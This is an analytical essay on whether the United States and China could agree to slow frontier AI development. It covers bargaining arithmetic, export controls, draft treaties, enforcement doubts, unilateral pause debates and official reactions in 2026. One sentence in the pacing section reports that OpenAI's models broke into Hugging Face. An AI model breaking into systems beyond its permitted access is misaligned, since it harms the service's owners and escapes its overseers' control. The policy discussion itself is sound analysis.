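Many Chinese commentators think America is offering China permanent second place. After the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump rejected the idea on the same day. In the Party-run Global Times, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused, and believed both were trying to contain China.

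The history of arms control may not reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long America and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, to which the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The LessWrong post *AI Safety in China* describes more demanding terms. Its Chinese writer argues that, after the Century of Humiliation, China would accept a treaty only if it gave China superiority in AI, and that America might have to coerce Taiwan into reunification. If Beijing insisted on this, Washington could not sign. But the writer also calls Beijing hard to predict and thinks it might agree to a treaty within six months, so these demands may not be its minimum terms.

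*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) agrees that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that America can get a mutual deal only if it is ready to threaten to throttle China. In the example, throttling cuts China's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, which makes refusing a deal less attractive but doesn't improve the deal itself. If Chinese leaders put p at 10%, they would still refuse an offer worth 30, because racing with a 20% chance of winning would be worth 32.4. So the threat has to come with better terms. An earlier proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), would have avoided the problem of second place by having both governments back the world's best lab together.

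America's lead in AI chips gives it something to threaten China with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that American firms would produce at least fifty times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2026, adjusted for performance. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, didn't expect to match Nvidia's 2024 chip, the H200, until late 2027. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as America that year. The production estimates don't show how much computing capacity Chinese labs have, though, because those labs also use foreign chips.

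China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how China has withheld critical minerals and magnets from America and made itself less dependent on the American market. Washington has also weakened its threat by loosening the restrictions. According to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, the administration has been auctioning access to American technology without a coherent strategy for competing with China.

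### The argument over export controls

America's main tool for slowing China's AI development is export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. People who want a pause disagree about whether these controls make one more likely.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, defended chip restrictions after the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule on sales to other countries. He expected chips sold to places such as Malaysia and the Gulf states to leak to China. He also attacked the argument that America might as well lift the controls because Chinese companies had done so well under them. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu had repeated a joke, made at lunch in China, that America should sanction the men's soccer team too, so that it would improve. Mowshowitz compared this to breaking the players'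 legs to help them.

Mowshowitz wrote that if officials were going to put winning the race first, they should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this a bizarre request. Trying harder to win seemed to him the opposite of what would promote cooperation. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who, lying under a jammed guillotine, tells the executioners how to fix it. Ngo thought that people in AI safety often see a path to a bad outcome and feel almost offended when others fail to follow it.

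The commenter orthonormal replied that Mowshowitz was addressing people who wanted America to build superintelligence before China, and arguing that their own goal required chip restrictions. Mowshowitz himself thought that nobody should build superintelligence soon, and that preventing this also required chip restrictions.

This means Mowshowitz wasn't inconsistent, but it doesn't address Ngo's point about cooperation. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, partly addressed it. Ruthenis mostly welcomed American blunders that slowed American AI, but conceded that a ban would be easier to negotiate or enforce if chips stayed in Western hands. Ruthenis would still have given up this advantage for a few more years before AGI.

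On the EA Forum, alesziegler argued that controls are a hostile step in the same field where the two countries need trust, and that they make sense only to someone very confident that superintelligence developed in America, or in a liberal democracy, will turn out well.

The example supports both sides. Controls that cut China's chance of winning to 20% make a fair deal more attractive to China, but they also raise America's chance to 80%. If America's payoffs mirror China's, a mutual race is then worth 84(1−p) to America, and it prefers a mutual pause only if the risk p is above about 29%. At even odds, it would prefer a pause at any risk above zero. Controls are therefore useful in bargaining only if Washington remains willing to trade them away.

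### What draft agreements ask of China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that starts with only America and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, the model that made it famous, so China would have to forbid its companies from training even models of that size.

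Governments would also have to find the chips they already have. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. The members would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and their own spying. Scher and colleagues don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

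The draft also restricts research, which many people will find harder to accept than limits on chips. It does so because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to go unmonitored could produce a model as capable as one trained at the banned threshold today. Members would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The draft assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

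Scher and colleagues admit that the deal would cede America's technological lead. That should appeal to Beijing, as should an equal seat on the council. But companies could keep running their existing models, and America has better models and more chips to run them on. The pause might also last for decades, so Chinese leaders could still see the deal as leaving China permanently in second place. Scher and colleagues don't claim that either government is ready to sign, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

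Plan A, from the team behind *AI 2027*, would do more for the country in second place. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The United States and China would forbid AI systems from rapidly improving AI, so that superintelligence arrived in about 2040 instead of within a few years. They would also publish what happens in frontier training centers, including training methods, so that other companies and countries could catch up.

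If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more compute than when they signed it and would race faster than before. Plan A would therefore make the new data centers easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's data centers, or America could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Either arrangement would partly address Alexander's worry that China would use a pause to improve its chips, though China would keep whatever it had learned about making them.

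Plan A argues that compliance can be checked because about 99% of the compute that matters is in large data centers that countries could declare. It estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new center. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. Plan A still puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

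### Whether Beijing could enforce a treaty

Chinese leaders could sign a treaty in good faith and still fail to control officials and companies. A critic who had lived in China made this objection to *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. The proposal begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent national regulators would license smaller models and could shut down training runs, prosecute people and dissolve companies.

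The critic doubted that any Chinese regulator could be independent enough to do this. Regulators answer to the Party and face pressure from ministries and well-connected companies. The critic imagined an official overlooking one underreported training run, then another, until a lab was close to superintelligence.

Local governments could shield AI labs from enforcement, because they are rewarded for growth and prestige, and a leading lab brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A lab might also train several models that each fell below the legal limit, then merge them into a more capable one.

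This objection is serious for a treaty that relies on Chinese regulators, but weaker for one that relies on foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check which methods labs use in medium-sized training runs, which should make the merging trick harder in declared facilities. But inspectors can only monitor facilities they know about, and a local official willing to disable an air monitor might also hide a data center.

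The critic thought a treaty with China might still be possible. China already accepts international inspections of its civil nuclear industry, where its own regulators are competent but not independent of the Party. The critic suggested doing the same for AI and using the Party committees inside companies to enforce the rules. The harder problem was that Beijing would have less reason to comply if it learned to make its own advanced chips. To keep China in the treaty, the critic wanted to offer it access to markets, chips with built-in limits on their use, and a promised share of the wealth from any safe AGI.

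## Whether an American slowdown would bring China along

Draft treaties mostly describe what the two governments would do after signing. Before they signed, somebody would probably have to move first. People who agree that AI could kill everyone have argued bitterly about whether anyone should and, if so, whether it should be an American company or the American government.

### Alexander, Irving and the company that stops first

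Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2026, opposed moving first. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for a view he thought was becoming popular among people worried about AI. According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if the race continues without them, and their employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to keep going. Alexander complained that the view came "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

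Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments. He doubts this will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, in which the most careful companies stay as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they would agree among themselves to pause, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stopped now and the attempt at a global pause then failed, they would no longer have the lead that this plan requires.

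Vitalik Buterin (2026) answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback is functionally the same as openly racing, since in both cases the supposed good guys hurry to build dangerous AI first. Alexander replied, in a passage that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he had repeatedly said he preferred a bargain, but that he doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wrote that countries should try hard to avoid war, but that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or its soldiers to desert.

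Pace offered a different analogy, in which the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The two analogies differ in where the danger comes from, because a careful AI company might wipe out everyone by accident, while Ukraine's army isn't likely to do that to Ukraine. Alexander's fallback makes sense only if the company's care reduces the risk more than its racing increases it.

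In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It offers to adapt the definition later with other companies and countries. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

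This is a conditional pause that starts before anyone else has agreed to it. Irving also disputed Alexander's assumption that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others do than to stop on their own. A company that makes such a promise must later decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether the others have done enough, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. His own plan doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the company would still have to judge whether anyone was following, and its investors would probably press it to conclude that nobody was.

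Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was that a global pause may well fail, in which case the fallback matters a great deal. He still expected reasonable calls to stop to help even the fallback, though he wasn't sure. But one company's pause would do little to persuade China. It would mainly put pressure on the company's American competitors, and if Anthropic stopped, officials in Beijing would still see OpenAI and Google training.

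### Pacing or pausing

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that he was convinced because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to this at once. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

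In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard had already objected to this part of the argument in September, in *The Race to What?* (2026). Bauschard agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how big a lead would matter and on which capabilities, how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and what China would do if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants it to have.

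Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But he writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If America alone slowed down and China kept going at full speed, China would probably catch up before the extra year or two was over. Amodei relies on export controls to make up the difference.

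The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and Plan A, thinks the difference is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wrote for the team that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. The team therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", followed by a very determined attempt to negotiate a slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and the Party seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down too.

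Yudkowsky wrote in his TIME letter that China must see that America isn't seeking an advantage, and Lifland's plan is meant to meet that condition. The plan might also persuade some Chinese officials that Americans believe their own warnings, since people seldom give up a lead because of a danger they have made up.

But a pause can also tempt China to keep developing AI and win the race while America is stopped, as in the earlier example. The threat to resume makes this less attractive, because staying out would only restart the race. The plan therefore depends on Beijing believing that America would resume, and on the talks being short enough that China gains little by dragging them out.

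Anthropic's steps so far are too small to test whether an American slowdown would bring China along. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if applied to every model from now on. The pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of about two months.

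Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic was racing to superintelligence with woefully inadequate safety standards. But he agreed with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also supported three bills that Amodei wants passed for this purpose. If they are right about the lead, the race objection is a weak argument against modest precautions, though it may be a stronger one against a long pause.

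### What a slowdown would cost

One measure of America's lead is how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. A LessWrong exchange in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) compared models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April. That gap matches the low end of Amodei's range and is much shorter than the 12 to 18 months that DeepSeek's founder gave his investors in May. Scores for public models don't reflect what either side has not released. Abu Baker concluded that America could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin without China.

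*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's advantage over China should be measured in compute rather than months. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. The slowdown he has in mind is something like a cap on the compute that labs spend on research, while they keep deploying AI.

A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because adding experiments and AI researchers brings diminishing returns. An American lab could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then keep up with China using only part of its compute.

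The rest of the compute would be free for other work. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America nine, and each spends half a unit on research. America then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers in the economy and the military, 17 times China's remaining half unit. Parrack also doubts that going at full speed saves time, noting that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

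He considers three objections: that China might pool its compute when America can't, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would narrow the gap, because America's compute is split among several rival companies. But a company with a third of the American total would still have about three times as much as all of China. An accidental loss of the lead looks recoverable while America has far more compute, unless AI is by then improving so fast that even a short Chinese lead is decisive. The failure of export controls would most damage his argument, because all of it depends on America having more chips.

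Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy American methods, or distill American models by training its own on their answers. A slower pace would at least give American labs time to improve their security.

Copying also supports one of the better arguments for a slowdown. If Chinese labs are fast followers, slowing the American labs slows the Chinese ones too, because they have less to copy. Suppose America is six months ahead and stops for six months. If China carries on at full speed, the lead disappears. If half of China's progress comes from copying and that half stops, America is still three months ahead. But copying wouldn't stop immediately, since Chinese labs could go on learning from models that Americans had already released. In the 2023 debate on the EA Forum, one skeptic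 of a pause granted that a similar argument had some truth, but still expected the gap to close, and expected most of the slowing to come early, when it mattered less.

This is why some people who worry about AI want to save the lead for later. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies need a lead over their competitors to take costly precautions, such as more monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker, whose post carried a sponsorship from the AI company Mechanize, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks an early pause would use up the lead before it is needed.

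Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which makes time more valuable now than it was then. But a long pause now would use up the lead that a later one would need, and nobody knows which would do more good. A pause that does little to delay dangerous AI, like Anthropic's six-week one, probably uses up little of the lead.

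### What happened when the companies asked

The companies called for a slowdown at a bad time in Washington. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away from America on AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him saying there would be "no day after tomorrow". Amodei published his first essay four days later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with it.

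President Trump dismissed the idea on 14 September and posted repeatedly that week about winning the race. Leavy agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). The American public may have been closer to Amodei's view. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

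Guo Jiakun's complaint about "fear-mongering" also came on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he said "confrontation and vicious competition" would also serve no one's interest, and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

Xinhua, the state news agency, worded Guo's statement differently in other languages. In its Chinese report, Guo objects to people spreading "all kinds of threat narratives", though the headline mentions only narratives about the threat of AI. Its Russian report adds that the news stories Guo was answering also included Amodei's view that China's advantages in AI could threaten American security. Guo may have been rejecting the claim that AI is dangerous, that China is dangerous, or both. He didn't say in any of these versions that China would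 refuse to slow down if America did.

The two governments were soon discussing AI anyway. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that America was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan that Sunday and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. By the time of Amodei's second essay, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

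In November Bessent described a dialogue on what he called "super intelligence", in which the US and China would compare how they test advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. Later that month Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi, but gave no details.

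Beijing never had to decide whether it would stop if America stopped, so these events don't show that China refused a slowdown. The proposal came from the heads of American companies that were still training models, and one of them wanted to keep export controls and deny authoritarian states the lead. The American president rejected it. When American officials did make China an offer, it was about sharing information.

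This doesn't show that Beijing was waiting for a better offer. After Trump said no, Chinese officials could have embarrassed him by endorsing a mutual slowdown, and they would have risked little because Washington wasn't going to accept. Guo talked about development instead, and November's *Qiushi* essay warned about human survival without suggesting that anyone slow down.

Some of China's senior AI advisers have also objected to slowing down at all. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Anthropic announced its delays, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back. He opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another", an argument that would still apply if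 America had already paused. But Gao advises the government and doesn't speak for it, and he had no American pause to respond to, since Anthropic's delays hardly amounted to one.

Amodei has since moved a little closer to asking for one. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that American companies shouldn't pause unless China did too, and that the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls that also constrain China, and that the Chinese Communist Party would limit AI at home because it saw a threat to its own rule.
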